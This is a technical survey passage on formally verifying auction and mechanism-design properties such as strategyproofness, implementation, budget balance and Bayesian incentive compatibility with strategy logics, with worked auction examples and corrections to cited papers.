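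The variables can also stand for a dominant strategy, if one exists. *Impossibilities for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2023) gives the general definition, in which a strategy is a function from an agent's valuation to behaviour in the mechanism. A strategy is dominant if it is at least as good as any other for every list of valuations and whatever strategies the others use. Strategies in SLK[F] already have this form, since they prescribe actions at positions that include the agent's type. Honest reporting is one such function. By the revelation principle, a mechanism with dominant strategies has a strategyproof direct-revelation counterpart, but calling the original mechanism strategyproof would be misleading.

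Extra stages also make dominance harder to achieve. Suppose Bob hears Ann's report in the second-price auction before making his own, and the winner and price depend on the reports as before. Bob can now use the strategy of reporting 2/3 if Ann has reported 1, and 1/3 otherwise. If Ann's type is 1, she gets a utility of 1/3 against this strategy by reporting honestly, but 2/3 by reporting 2/3. DSE(s) with honest reports therefore has value −1. The binding keeps Bob's *strategy* the same in the two plays, but his report can change with Ann's.

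Bob gains nothing by behaving like this, since he loses the painting either way, but dominance covers all his strategies, including pointless ones. NE(s) with honest reports still has value 1 at all nine initial positions, because an honest Bob reports the same type whatever Ann announces. Checking NE in place of DSE is therefore valid for sealed bids but not for open ones. Whether the failure of DSE should worry a designer depends on whether bidders might respond to each other this way, for example out of spite or to punish a rival.

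A weaker requirement is that honesty is best on average, given the probabilities of the others' types, if the others are honest too. *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (2014) contrasts this Bayesian notion with dominance, which is far more robust. Expressing the Bayesian notion requires a logic with probabilities, although honesty is again expressed through the assignment.

### How much a lie can gain

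DSE(s) has the value −1 if a lie can gain anything, regardless of how much. A designer may well want to know the size of the gain, because strategyproofness often requires sacrificing other goals. *Quantifying the Strategyproofness of Mechanisms via Metrics on Payoff Distributions* (2012) lists budget balance, revenue and simple rules among the goals that can conflict with it.

Bouyer and colleagues point out that SL[F] can express how far a list of strategies is from a Nash equilibrium, meaning how much an agent could gain by deviating. The 2024 slides give a formula for it:

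∃t diff( (−a, s<sub>−a</sub>)(a, t) final<sub>a</sub>, (everyone, s) final<sub>a</sub> )

where diff(x, y) is x − y or 0, whichever is higher. (The slides allow any goal in place of final<sub>a</sub>.)

A graded formula for strategyproofness follows from the semantics in much the same way, though it is a consequence of the published definitions and not itself a published result. It replaces the comparison in DS by a subtraction:

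GDS(s<sub>a</sub>, a) = ∀t [ (a, s<sub>a</sub>)(−a, t<sub>−a</sub>) final<sub>a</sub> − (a, t<sub>a</sub>)(−a, t<sub>−a</sub>) final<sub>a</sub> ]

When s<sub>a</sub> is the honest strategy, each subtraction gives the agent's payoff from honesty minus its payoff from the alternative. The quantifier takes the minimum of these differences, which is minus the most the agent can gain by lying, over all possible reports by the others. This minimum is never above 0, because honesty is one of the alternatives. The graded version of DSE is the minimum of GDS over all agents, and a direct-revelation mechanism is strategyproof if and only if this minimum is 0 at every initial position.

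In the first-price auction, when Ann's type is 1, she gains the most from misreporting if Bob reports 1/3. She gets 0 by reporting honestly and 2/3 by reporting 1/3, so the value is −2/3. The table shows the value at each of the nine initial positions.

| | Bob's type 1/3 | Bob's type 2/3 | Bob's type 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's type 1/3 | 0 | 0 | −1/3 |
| Ann's type 2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Ann's type 1 | −2/3 | −2/3 | −2/3 |

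Maubert and colleagues define the value of a sentence in a whole model as its minimum over the initial positions. With honest strategies assigned, the graded formula has value −2/3 for the first-price auction, 0 for the second-price auction, and −1/3 for an auction in which the winner pays the average of the two reports. In the average-price auction, when Bob reports 1/3, Ann with type 1 pays 2/3 if she reports honestly but could pay 1/3 with a lower report. DSE(s) is false for both the first-price and the average-price auction, whereas the graded values show that the average price halves the largest gain from misreporting.

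These numbers are worst cases, so −2/3 reflects what Ann could gain if Bob reported 1/3, however unlikely that is. They also depend on the list of types. If the types were 1/10, 2/10 and so on up to 1, Ann could win the first-price auction for 1/10 and the value would be −9/10. Two rules can therefore be meaningfully compared only if both use the same types and the same scale. Since two utilities can differ by more than 1, the designer may have to scale valuations and payments down further to keep the difference within range.

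The graded value also differs from that of other formulas in that 0, rather than 1, represents complete success. A designer who wants to combine it with other requirements by "and" can add 1 to it, so that a strategyproof mechanism gets 1 and the first-price auction above gets 1/3. To accept gains of up to ε, the designer can check whether the original value is at least −ε.

### Coalitions that lie together

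Several agents who coordinate their lies may still be able to manipulate a strategyproof mechanism. The 2024 slides mention *m-resilient* equilibria, which tolerate deviations by coalitions of up to *m* agents. The dominance formula extends to coalitions without new operators, but one must first define what it means for a group to gain.

For a coalition C, let

- lie<sub>a</sub> = (C, t<sub>C</sub>)(−C, t<sub>−C</sub>) final<sub>a</sub>
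- honest<sub>a</sub> = (C, s<sub>C</sub>)(−C, t<sub>−C</sub>) final<sub>a</sub>

where −C stands for everyone outside C. These are the final utilities of agent *a* when the members of C lie and when they are honest, with the same strategies for the outsiders. One formula for group strategyproofness is then

GSP(s) = for every coalition C, ∀t, for some agent *a* in C, lie<sub>a</sub> ≤ honest<sub>a</sub>

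The formula means that every joint lie leaves at least one member no better off, so it rules out only lies that make *all* members strictly better off. The core uses the same notion of group gain. "For some agent" comes after ∀t, so the member who fails to gain can differ from lie to lie. For single-member coalitions, the formula reduces to DS.

The second-price auction satisfies GSP(s) because Ann and Bob cannot both win the painting, and whoever loses has utility 0, which is no more than they would have got by reporting honestly. But collusion can still benefit one bidder without harming the other. Suppose again that Ann's type is 1 and Bob's is 2/3. If Bob reports 1/3, Ann pays 1/3 instead of 2/3, so her utility rises from 1/3 to 2/3 while Bob's stays at 0. He might do this as a favour, or because Ann has promised him a share. Stricter formulas change only the final condition, and the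 last column gives their values for the second-price auction at this position.

| A coalition gains if | Condition on every joint lie | Value |
|---|---|---|
| all members gain | some member has lie<sub>a</sub> ≤ honest<sub>a</sub> | 1 |
| at least one gains and none loses | some member has lie<sub>a</sub> < honest<sub>a</sub>, or all have lie<sub>a</sub> ≤ honest<sub>a</sub> | −1 |
| the members gain in total | the sum of lie<sub>a</sub> over C is at most the sum of honest<sub>a</sub> | −1 |

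The third condition is the right one if members can pay each other after the auction, because they can then divide any total gain so that everyone benefits. All three conditions are also demanding because their formulas describe one initial position at a time, so a profitable lie counts as a violation even if the colluders could find it only by telling each other their types.

The number of clauses grows quickly, since ten agents can form 1,023 coalitions. Limiting coalitions to two agents, as in a 2-resilient equilibrium, leaves 55. In the graded approach, replacing the comparison in the third condition with a subtraction gives minus the largest total gain from collusion. In the second-price auction this gain is 2/3 and arises when both bidders have type 1. Ann pays 1 if both report honestly, but only 1/3 if Bob reports 1/3 instead.

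## Formulas for implementation, participation, efficiency, budget balance and revenue

A strategyproof mechanism can still be useless. If an auctioneer always keeps the painting and charges nobody, no bidder can gain by lying, because no report changes the outcome. A designer therefore also needs formulas that describe a mechanism's outcome.

### Implementing a social choice function

A social choice function *f* gives the wanted allocation x<sub>a</sub>(θ) and payment p<sub>a</sub>(θ) of every agent *a* at each type profile θ. At a final position, the formula

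outcome(θ) = for every agent *a*, allocation<sub>a</sub> = x<sub>a</sub>(θ) and pay<sub>a</sub> = p<sub>a</sub>(θ)

has value 1 if the mechanism has produced exactly this result, and −1 otherwise. Maubert and colleagues combine it with one of the equilibrium formulas, NE or DSE, written E here:

impl(f, E, θ) = ∃s [ E(s) and (everyone, s) eventually (*ter* and outcome(θ)) ]

Their theorem is that a mechanism implements *f* in equilibria of kind E if and only if, for every θ, impl(f, E, θ) has value 1 at the initial position for θ. The proof combines two facts. E(s) has value 1 only when *s* stands for an equilibrium, and *ter* is −1 until the end, so the second part can reach 1 only at the final position. (The printed formula lacks the binding (everyone, s). Without it, the second part would describe whatever strategies the agents had before, and the formula would not be a sentence.)

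The theorem closely follows their definition of implementation, so the definition deserves most of the scrutiny. Like Nisan's, it requires only that *some* equilibrium has the desired outcome, so other equilibria may have worse ones. The equilibrium may also change from one type profile to the next, even in ways that would require the agents to know more than they do.

The formula impl allows a different equilibrium at each initial position, but the usual textbook definition does not. Thielen and Krumke (2009), in *Complexity of Strong Implementability*, require a single list of strategies, each covering all of an agent's types, to produce *f* at every profile.

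### What the Dutch auction implements

The first-price social choice function gives the good to the agent with the highest type and charges the winner that type, so the winner's utility is 0. Maubert and colleagues state that the Dutch auction implements this function, assuming a Nash equilibrium exists. This is surprising, since a bidder with type 1 would rather wait for a lower price.

In the small Dutch auction described earlier, the prices are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, Ann's type is 2/3 or 1, Bob's is 1/3 or 2/3, and ties go to Ann. Suppose Ann's type is 1 and Bob's is 1/3. For each of the four prices, it is a Nash equilibrium for both to plan to bid at that price. Ann wins the tie, and she would pay more by bidding earlier or lose the painting to Bob by waiting. Bob could win only by bidding earlier, and he would then pay at least what the painting is worth to him.

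The auctioneer's revenue in equilibrium can therefore range from 0 to 1. The first-price function requires the equilibrium at price 1, in which Bob offers three times his valuation and relies on Ann winning the tie. When Ann's type is 2/3, the function requires her to pay 2/3, and it is again an equilibrium for both to bid at 2/3. The same plans work if Bob's type is 2/3, so impl has value 1 at all four initial positions and the claim is true in this model.

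However, no single strategy for Bob supports all these equilibria, because he would have to act differently in two positions he cannot tell apart. If Ann's type is 1, Bob has to bid at price 1, because otherwise she could wait and buy at 2/3. If her type is 2/3, he has to wait at price 1, because otherwise somebody buys the painting at 1. The Dutch auction in this model therefore does not implement the first-price function under the textbook definition.

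Dominant strategies don't remove the problem completely. Suppose Carol, who has no interest in the painting, names either Ann or Bob, and that person gets it for free. Every strategy is dominant for Carol because she is indifferent, and for Ann and Bob because they have no influence. At each type profile, some dominant-strategy equilibrium gives the painting to whoever values it most. The mechanism passes the test for implementing this choice, even though Carol has no idea who that is. (This example and the next formula are not from the literature.)

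To require one list of strategies for all profiles, a designer can add an idle agent O who cannot tell any positions apart, and mark the initial positions with a fact *init*:

∃s K<sub>O</sub> [ *init* → (E(s) and (everyone, s) eventually (*ter* and outcome)) ]

The knowledge operator takes the minimum over all positions, with the strategies held fixed. Here outcome must compute *f* from the types recorded in the position. The formula has value −1 for the Dutch auction with the first-price function, and for Carol's mechanism if Ann and Bob can each have the higher type.

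### Requiring every equilibrium to produce the outcome

Thielen and Krumke call implementation *strong* if at least one equilibrium exists and every equilibrium yields the wanted outcome. In the notation used here, the corresponding formula is

strong(f, E, θ) = impl(f, E, θ) and ∀s [ E(s) → (everyone, s) eventually (*ter* and outcome(θ)) ]

The first part is necessary because a mechanism without any equilibria would satisfy the second part trivially.

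The Dutch auction fails this strict test for the first-price function, since Ann can pay 0, 1/3 or 2/3 in equilibrium as well as 1. Even the second-price auction with types 1/3, 2/3 and 1 fails it in dominant strategies. When Ann's type is 1, reporting 2/3 is also a dominant strategy for her, because the only win she gives up is the tie at price 1, which is worth nothing to her. If Bob's type is also 1 and he reports it honestly, Ann wins at price 1 if she reports 1, but Bob wins at price 2/3 if she reports 2/3. The painting still goes to someone who values it at 1, but the auctioneer earns less.

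The revelation principle also fails for strong implementation, so a designer cannot consider only direct-revelation mechanisms. Thielen and Krumke use mechanisms with additional bids. These bids eliminate each bad equilibrium by giving some agent a reason to deviate from it, but they give no agent a reason to deviate when everyone is honest. Their results are for Bayesian equilibria, which depend on probabilities.

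### Five properties of the outcome

Maubert and colleagues express other properties by adding a condition φ to the implementation formula:

capture(f, E, θ, φ) = ∃s [ E(s) and (everyone, s) eventually (*ter* and outcome(θ) and φ) ]

If the mechanism implements *f*, then *f* has the property if and only if this formula has value 1 at every initial position. The table lists the conditions.

| Property | Condition φ | Meaning |
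|---|---|---|
| Individual rationality | for every agent *a*, 0 ≤ util<sub>a</sub> | nobody ends up worse off than by staying out |
| Efficiency | the sum of v<sub>a</sub>(allocation, type<sub>a</sub>) equals maxv<sub>θ</sub> | no other allocation has a higher total valuation |
| Strong budget balance | 0 = the sum of pay<sub>a</sub> | the agents' payments cancel out |
| Weak budget balance | 0 ≤ the sum of pay<sub>a</sub> | the mechanism does not run a deficit |
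| Pareto optimality | for every agent *a* and alternative α, if *a* would prefer α, then some agent *b* would be worse off under α | nobody can gain unless somebody else loses |

All five conditions apply at the final position, which is why *ter* is inside "eventually". Individual rationality is a strong, *ex post* requirement because a bidder must not lose at any type profile, even if gains at other profiles would make up for the loss.

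The Dutch auction is individually rational in equilibrium because a bidder can always wait and get 0. It also satisfies weak budget balance, since no price is negative. Strong budget balance is mainly useful when the sellers are agents too and receive what the buyers pay. If the only agents are bidders, it means the auctioneer earns nothing.

The efficiency condition compares the total valuation with a constant, maxv<sub>θ</sub>. The model checker does not compute this constant, so someone has to compute it beforehand for each type profile. This is easy for a single good, such as a painting, but with many goods it can be the hardest part of the problem.

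Pareto optimality depends on which alternatives the designer lists and on who counts as an agent. Suppose Ann wins a second-price auction and pays 2/3. If the alternatives include Ann winning and paying 1/3, she prefers that and Bob is indifferent, so the outcome is not Pareto optimal. The lower payment hurts only the auctioneer, who is not an agent in the model. If the auctioneer were an agent whose utility is the revenue, this alternative would no longer rule out Pareto optimality.

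The capture formula is less informative than it looks. Since outcome(θ) already fixes all the allocations and payments, anyone who knows that the mechanism implements *f* could check the five conditions directly on *f*, without a game graph. The graph becomes useful again if the formula leaves out outcome(θ), as Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues do in *Automated Synthesis of Mechanisms*:

best(φ) = ∃s [ NE(s) and (everyone, s) eventually (*ter* and φ) ]

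This gives the highest value of φ in any Nash equilibrium. The natural counterpart for the lowest value is

worst(φ) = ∀s [ NE(s) → (everyone, s) eventually (*ter* and φ) ]

In the Dutch auction with types 1 and 1/3, if φ is the total payment, the best value is 1 and the worst is 0. If φ is the total valuation, both are 1, because Ann gets the painting in every equilibrium. Every equilibrium at this profile is therefore efficient, but the designer cannot count on any revenue.

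### Revenue and what the bidders know

An auctioneer who knows little about the bidders may still be able to use what the bidders know about each other. Chen and Micali's *Mechanism design with possibilistic beliefs* (2013) proposes a revenue target based on the bidders' beliefs about each other. A *possibilistic* belief is the set of type profiles that an agent considers possible, without probabilities. For each bidder, there is a highest amount such that the bidder is sure somebody values the good at that amount or more. The target, called the *second-belief benchmark*, is the second-highest of these amounts.

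Maubert and colleagues express it with the knowledge operator:

sure<sub>a</sub> = K<sub>a</sub> (the highest type of any agent)

second = the second-highest of the values sure<sub>a</sub>

In the Dutch auction, suppose again that Ann's type is 1 and Bob's is 1/3. Ann is sure that the highest type is 1, because it is hers. Bob knows only that Ann's type is 2/3 or 1, so he is sure that the highest type is at least 2/3. The benchmark is therefore 2/3, whereas the second-highest valuation is 1/3. The benchmark is never below the second-highest valuation, because each bidder is sure that the highest type is at least their own.

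In an auction with several rounds, bidders may learn about each other during play, so the designer has to choose when to measure their beliefs. For the beliefs just before the last round, Maubert and colleagues use

last-second = eventually (next *ter* and second)

revenue = eventually (*ter* and the sum of pay<sub>a</sub>)

and require, for a small margin ε, that every equilibrium satisfy

∀s [ E(s) → (everyone, s) (last-second − ε ≤ revenue) ]

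To use the initial beliefs, one replaces last-second by second, evaluated at the initial position.

The formula for last-second has a small flaw because it includes beliefs formed after the last round. A final position leads back to itself, so "next *ter*" is also true there. If the auctioneer published both types at the end, the benchmark at the final position would be 1 and the target would be too high. Adding "not *ter*" inside the brackets fixes this. The Dutch auction is unaffected because its bidders never observe each other's types.

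The Dutch auction fails this test for Nash equilibria and any ε below 2/3, because one equilibrium has revenue 0. It passes for dominant-strategy equilibria, but only because Ann has no dominant strategy, so there are no equilibria to check. As with strong implementation, the designer should also require that an equilibrium exists.

The formula with NE or DSE also does not test the original result's guarantee. *Mechanism design with possibilistic beliefs* proves that traditional notions of implementation cannot meaningfully achieve the benchmark. Chen and Micali's mechanism achieves it using a notion that assumes only that the bidders are rational and believe one another to be rational. Testing that guarantee would require a formula for their solution concept.

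For auctions of several different goods, *Leveraging possibilistic beliefs in unrestricted combinatorial auctions* (Chen and Micali, 2016) uses another benchmark, the most that the best-informed player would be sure to earn by offering the goods to the others at fixed prices. Its mechanism guarantees at least half of this amount. Maubert and colleagues expect that SLK[F] can express the benchmark in a similar way, but the mechanism is randomized, so it does not fit their deterministic models.

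### Combinations that theory rules out

Some combinations of these properties are impossible, and a designer who knows which ones can avoid searching for them. Nakamura (2026), in *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*, restates a 1977 result by Green and Laffont. In their setting, a group chooses between a status quo, worth 0 to everyone, and other alternatives, which may have any positive or negative value to each member. No mechanism can implement, in dominant strategies, a rule that is efficient, individually rational and free of deficits. Strong budget balance is stricter than avoiding a deficit, so it cannot be combined with efficiency and individual rationality in this setting either.

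Othman and Sandholm's *How Pervasive Is the Myerson-Satterthwaite Impossibility?* illustrates a budget deficit with a buyer who values an item at 1 or 3 and a seller who values it at 0 or 2. Efficiency requires a trade unless the buyer's value is 1 and the seller's is 2.

- If the seller's value is 0, the item changes hands whatever the buyer reports. The buyer must therefore pay the same amount for both reports, and at most 1, or a buyer with value 1 would lose.
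- If the buyer's value is 3, the item also changes hands whatever the seller reports. The seller must therefore receive the same amount for both reports, and at least 2.

When the values are 3 and 0, the buyer pays at most 1 and the seller receives at least 2, so someone else has to supply the difference. By the revelation principle, extra rounds of bargaining cannot remove this shortfall.

The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem of 1983 extends the impossibility to a weaker form of incentive compatibility. It concerns one buyer and one seller with independent private values, drawn from overlapping continuous distributions without gaps. No mechanism is then both efficient and free of deficits, even if honesty only has to be best on average and each side only has to expect not to lose.

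This theorem does not directly apply to the finite lists of types that model checkers use. Othman and Sandholm tested finite cases with linear programming. In the two-value example, about 85% of 30,000 randomly drawn pairs of probabilities allowed a suitable mechanism. When they derived the probabilities from uniform distributions, a suitable mechanism existed with up to four values per side but not with five or more. With completely random probabilities, the share of cases with a suitable mechanism fell from 97% at three values per side to 0.1% at ten. So even if a model checker finds a mechanism for a short list of types, there may be none for a longer list.

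Whether an auction can resist collusion also depends on which values bidders may have. *Collusion-proof and Fair Auctions* (Hagen, 2019) looks for auctions in which no coalition can benefit one member without harming another, a condition the second-price auction fails. Hagen also requires that bidders with equal values get equal utility, and excludes auctions in which everyone's utility is always the same. Such auctions exist if and only if there is a highest possible value with a gap below it. For example, if the possible values are 1/3, 2/3 and 1, one such auction sells only to a bidder who reports 1, at a price of 5/6, and pays each loser 1/6 whenever there is a sale. If every number from 0 to 1 is a possible value, no such auction exists.

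The order of quantifiers also matters here. Suppose the buyer and seller in the trading example each name a whole-number price from 0 to 3, and they trade at the buyer's price if it is at least the seller's. At each of the three profiles where trade is efficient, it is a Nash equilibrium for both to name the same price between their values. When the buyer's value is 1 and the seller's is 2, it is an equilibrium for the buyer to name 0 and the seller 3, so that they don't trade. The capture formula with NE therefore has value 1 at every profile for individual rationality, efficiency and strong budget balance together. This does not contradict either theorem, because the equilibria depend on both values and each trader knows only one. Carol could pass the same test with DSE in place of NE by setting the terms of trade herself. A checker is certain to reject the impossible combinations only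 if the formula requires one list of strategies for all profiles.

A designer with extra information can sometimes achieve combinations of properties that are otherwise impossible. Nakamura asks how much the designer must know about the *maximal surplus*, the largest total gain over the status quo. For two landowners settling a boundary dispute, the designer only needs to know that the maximal surplus, if positive, lies between *r*/2 and *r* for some amount *r*. A mechanism can then pick an efficient settlement in dominant strategies, with neither owner worse off and no outside subsidy. With *n* parties, the range narrows to between (*n* − 1)*r*/*n* and *r*. Nakamura's solution requires the designer to know the exact surplus if the payments must sum to zero. Without such information, Mittelmann and colleagues suggest giving up exact efficiency and maximising the total valuation as far as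 the other requirements allow. The numerical values of SL[F] make this possible.

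## Chance, prior beliefs and limited memory

The formulas so far can express a mechanism's best or worst result, but not its average. Economists usually model bidders using averages, because a bidder who cannot see a rival's type may still know which types are likely. Some mechanisms also choose outcomes at random. Probabilistic Strategy Logic covers both cases. Other work keeps deterministic models and limits how complicated the agents' strategies may be.

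### What SL[F] cannot average

In SL[F], a list of strategies produces a single play, so the logic can't directly represent the rule that draws one ballot at random. Suppose voters 1, 2 and 3 name *a*, *b* and *c*, and voter 1 values these candidates at 3, 1 and 0. Naming *a* honestly gives voter 1 an average of 4/3, while naming *b* would give 2/3. A modeller could represent the draw as an extra agent, like Environment in the MOCHA program, but a formula could then refer only to the best and worst draws. The worst draw elects *c* with either ballot, so a worst-case comparison doesn't show that the honest ballot has a higher average.

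Beliefs cause a similar problem because K<sub>Ann</sub> takes a minimum, so a rival type with one chance in a thousand counts as much as a near-certain one. *Verification of Bayesian Mechanisms with Strategy Logic* (Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues, 2023) concludes that SL[F] cannot express the probabilistic features that Bayesian mechanisms need.

This claim is slightly too strong for deterministic mechanisms. If the types are parameters of the formula, F can include an averaging function whose weights are the probabilities of the types. This follows from the definitions and is not a published result. The method does not work when the mechanism or the bidders randomise.

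### Bayesian incentive compatibility

A *prior* is a probability distribution over type profiles, and all the agents know this distribution. In a *Bayesian-Nash equilibrium*, each agent has a strategy for each possible type, and no agent of any type could raise their expected utility by switching strategies, given the prior and the others' strategies. A direct-revelation mechanism is *Bayesian incentive compatible* (BIC) if honest reporting is a Bayesian-Nash equilibrium.

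The dAGVA mechanism, which economists published in 1979, is BIC but not strategyproof. Suppose a painting is worth 4 or 12 to Ann and 2 or 8 to Bob, with all four combinations equally likely. The painting goes to whoever reports the higher value. Each report also earns a credit, equal to the average value the other bidder would get if that bidder were honest:

- Ann's report of 4 earns 4, because Bob then wins half the time with a value of 8. Her report of 12 earns 0.
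- Bob's report of 2 earns 8, because Ann then always wins and her average value is 8. His report of 8 earns 6.

Ann pays Bob the difference between his credit and hers. The table gives her utility.

| Ann's type | Ann reports | Bob reports 2 | Bob reports 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 (honest) | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 12 | 4 | 8 | −2 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 (honest) | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| 4 | 12 | −4 | −2 | −3 |

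Honesty has the higher average for both of Ann's types, and the same is true for Bob, so the mechanism is BIC. It isn't strategyproof, because that requires honesty to do at least as well as lying in every column, not just on average. If Ann's type is 12 and she finds out that Bob will report 2, she can report 4 and get 8 instead of 4.

The averages also depend on the prior. If the payments stay the same but Ann believes that Bob's value is 2 with a probability above 2/3, she should lie when her type is 12. *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* (2026) treats games in which the players do not know the prior and have to learn about it. Relying on a prior lets the designer give the painting to whoever values it most and have the payments cancel out, whereas in a second-price auction the price goes to the auctioneer.

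Whether Ann wants to take part depends on when she decides. Before she learns her type (*ex ante*), she expects 2. Once she knows it (*interim*), she expects either 5 or −1, and she would rather stay out if her type is 4. When all the types are known (*ex post*), Ann gets 4, 6, 0 or −2 if she reports her type honestly.

### Probabilities inside Strategy Logic

Aminof, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019) introduced PSL in *Probabilistic Strategy Logic*. In its models, a joint action leads to a probability distribution over next positions, and a strategy can choose among actions at random. PSL adds the term P<sub>s</sub>(ψ), the probability that ψ holds when the agents follow the strategies *s*. Formulas can add, subtract and multiply such terms and compare the results. Unlike in SL[F], every formula, including every basic fact, is true or false, so the model records a payment of 4 as the fact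 "Ann pays 4".

*Formal Verification of Bayesian Mechanisms* (Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues, 2023) applies PSL to mechanism design. Its models contain no types. The prior is written into the formula as numbers, and every agent has a separate strategy variable for each type, four variables in the example above. This keeps types private without a knowledge operator, since no position reveals them.

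Let θ be a type profile, s(θ) the strategies the agents use when they have those types, and u<sub>a</sub>(θ<sub>a</sub>, α) agent *a*'s utility from the alternative α, which is an outcome together with everyone's payments. Agent *a*'s expected utility when the types are θ is

post<sub>a</sub>(s, θ) = the sum over all α of u<sub>a</sub>(θ<sub>a</sub>, α) × P<sub>s(θ)</sub>(eventually (*ter* and α))

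This averages over the mechanism's lotteries and the agents' own randomising. An agent who knows only their own type also has to average over the others' types θ<sub>−a</sub>:

interim<sub>a</sub>(s, θ<sub>a</sub>) = the sum over all θ<sub>−a</sub> of d(θ<sub>−a</sub> | θ<sub>a</sub>) × post<sub>a</sub>(s, θ)

where d(θ<sub>−a</sub> | θ<sub>a</sub>) is the probability of the others' types given *a*'s own. The equilibrium formula is then

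BNE(s) = for every agent *a* and type θ<sub>a</sub>, ∀t [ interim<sub>a</sub>((s<sub>−a</sub>, t), θ<sub>a</sub>) ≤ interim<sub>a</sub>(s, θ<sub>a</sub>) ]

A mechanism is BIC if and only if BNE(s) is true when the variables stand for honest reports.

Mittelmann and colleagues also write formulas for Nash equilibrium, ex ante equilibrium, interim individual rationality, and implementing a social choice function whose results are lotteries. They define strategyproofness but give no PSL formula for it. We can build one from post<sub>a</sub> by letting *t* range over everyone's strategies, as in DS. For a mechanism that draws lots, the formula would mean that honesty is best on average over the draw, whatever the others report.

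They use dAGVA to show that a mechanism can have a Bayesian-Nash equilibrium in which everyone reports honestly, yet fail interim individual rationality. The same happens in the example above. Ann would rather not take part when her type is 4, and no other equilibrium could change that, because honesty is the only Bayesian-Nash equilibrium even if bidders may randomise.

### Buy it now or take a chance

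Their main worked example is the BIN-TAC auction, in which bidders first choose between "buy it now" and "take a chance". If only one bidder chooses to buy, that bidder gets the good at a fixed price. If several do, they compete in a second-price auction with that price as the minimum. If nobody does, everyone bids, and the auctioneer picks one of the *h* highest bidders at random. The chosen bidder pays the next bid below those *h* or a minimum price, whichever is higher. This minimum is lower than the fixed price.

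Suppose there are two bidders, *h* is 2, the fixed price is 6 and the lower minimum is 2. If the other bidder takes a chance, a bidder with value *v* gets *v* − 6 by buying and (*v* − 2)/2 on average by taking a chance. Buying is better if *v* is above 10. With more than two bidders, the price after the random draw depends on the others' bids, so this threshold depends on the prior.

Mittelmann and colleagues use a general result from the economics literature: the auction has exactly one symmetric Bayesian-Nash equilibrium without randomising, and this equilibrium has such a threshold. They state that BNE is true of these strategies. This claim relies on the economists' proof, since the paper reports no run of a model checker. (The printed equation for the threshold has the highest possible value on the right-hand side, where the threshold should be.)

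### What can be decided

A checker cannot try randomised strategies one at a time, because there are infinitely many. Aminof and colleagues translate the question into a statement about real numbers, with a variable for the probability of each action at each position. In the dAGVA example, if Ann has type 12 and reports 4 with probability *q*, her expected payoff is 5 − 2*q*. The checker must therefore test, among other things, whether 5 − 2*q* ≤ 5 for every *q* from 0 to 1. An algorithm can decide whether any statement of this kind is true.

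For memoryless strategies, the method needs space exponential in the size of the model and triply exponential in the size of the formula. If strategies can depend on the history of play, the problem is undecidable, even with a single agent. Mittelmann and colleagues quote the triply exponential bound, but checking their equilibrium formulas should take less space. Aminof and colleagues prove that exponential space is enough if each temporal operator comes directly after a P and the P terms are nested only to a fixed depth. In BNE, "eventually" always comes directly after a P, and no P contains another.

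The formulas can still be very long, because they have terms for every type profile. An auction with ten bidders and ten possible types per bidder has ten billion profiles. Researchers can avoid such long formulas by using a proof assistant to prove Bayesian incentive compatibility for a whole family of mechanisms at once, which takes more human work.

Tools for games with chance are improving. PSTV, a browser-based tool that Jamroga and Kurpiewski presented in 2026, checks what agents can bring about under chance and imperfect information. These are ATL-style properties, which do not compare two strategies. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (2025) addresses equilibria directly, for games with a limited number of rounds.

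### Repeated keyword auctions

Search engines auction advertising slots each time someone searches for a keyword, so the same advertisers compete repeatedly. *Reasoning about Human-Friendly Strategies in Repeated Keyword Auctions* (Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues, 2022) studies the usual rule, the *generalised second-price auction*. Advertisers bid an amount per click, and the highest bidder gets the top slot, the second-highest gets the next, and so on. Each pays the bid of the advertiser ranked just below.

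Despite its name, this auction is not strategyproof. Suppose a click is worth 10 to Ann, 8 to Bob and 2 to Dan, and there are two slots, which attract clicks on 50% and 40% of searches. If everyone bids truthfully, Ann pays 8 per click for the top slot and earns 0.5 × 2 = 1 per search. If she bids 5 instead, she gets the second slot for 2 per click and earns 0.4 × 8 = 3.2.

Strategies in a repeated auction can be extremely complicated. For example, a bidder might punish rivals many rounds later. Belardinelli and colleagues therefore consider only *natural strategies*, which are short lists of condition-action rules such as "if the top slot last cost at least 8, bid 5; otherwise bid 10". The agent follows the first rule whose condition holds, and the last condition is always true. Conditions can refer to what the agent knows and, in strategies with recall, to patterns in the history of play,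 such as whether the current prices have appeared before. The size of a strategy is the total number of symbols in its conditions, and the quantifier ∀t<sup>≤k</sup> covers only strategies of size at most *k*.

One natural strategy is *balanced bidding*. The advertiser assumes the other bids will stay the same, picks the slot that would be most profitable at current prices, and bids the price at which the slot above would be equally profitable. If Bob aims for the second slot at 2 per click, he earns 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. He would earn the same from the top slot at 3.2 per click, so he bids 3.2. Ann then pays 3.2 per click for the top slot, the same as she would under a VCG mechanism.

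Belardinelli and colleagues write "eventually always *VCG outcome*" for bids that settle on the VCG allocation and prices. (Their formula should divide the VCG payments, which are per search, by the click rates, because it compares them with prices per click.) The results, which build on earlier economics, depend on the strategy all the advertisers use:

| Strategy | Result |
|---|---|
| Balanced bidding | settles on the VCG outcome with two slots, but can go round in circles with three or more |
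| Restricted balanced bidding, which never aims above the present slot | always settles on the VCG outcome |
| Balanced bidding with recall, which switches to the restricted rule when an outcome repeats | always settles on the VCG outcome |

These results hold only if the list of possible bids is fine enough. The rules require the balanced amount exactly, so if bids come in whole units, none of Bob's earlier rules matches 3.2 and his last rule makes him bid 0.

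Bids are *locally envy-free* if no advertiser would rather have the slot just above at its current price. Bids can satisfy Belardinelli and colleagues' formula for this without being a Nash equilibrium, contrary to another of their printed claims. The honest bids above are a counterexample. Bob would earn 0 in the top slot at a price of 8, and Dan would earn 0 in the second slot at a price of 2, so neither envies anyone. But Ann gains by bidding 5, so the bids are not an equilibrium. In economics, the term covers only bids that are already an equilibrium, so the formula needs NE as an extra clause.

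### When only simple deviations count

The paper's equilibrium formula for natural strategies is

NE(s, k) = for every agent *a*, ∀t<sup>≤k</sup> [ (−a, s<sub>−a</sub>)(a, t) next util<sub>a</sub> ≤ (everyone, s) next util<sub>a</sub> ]

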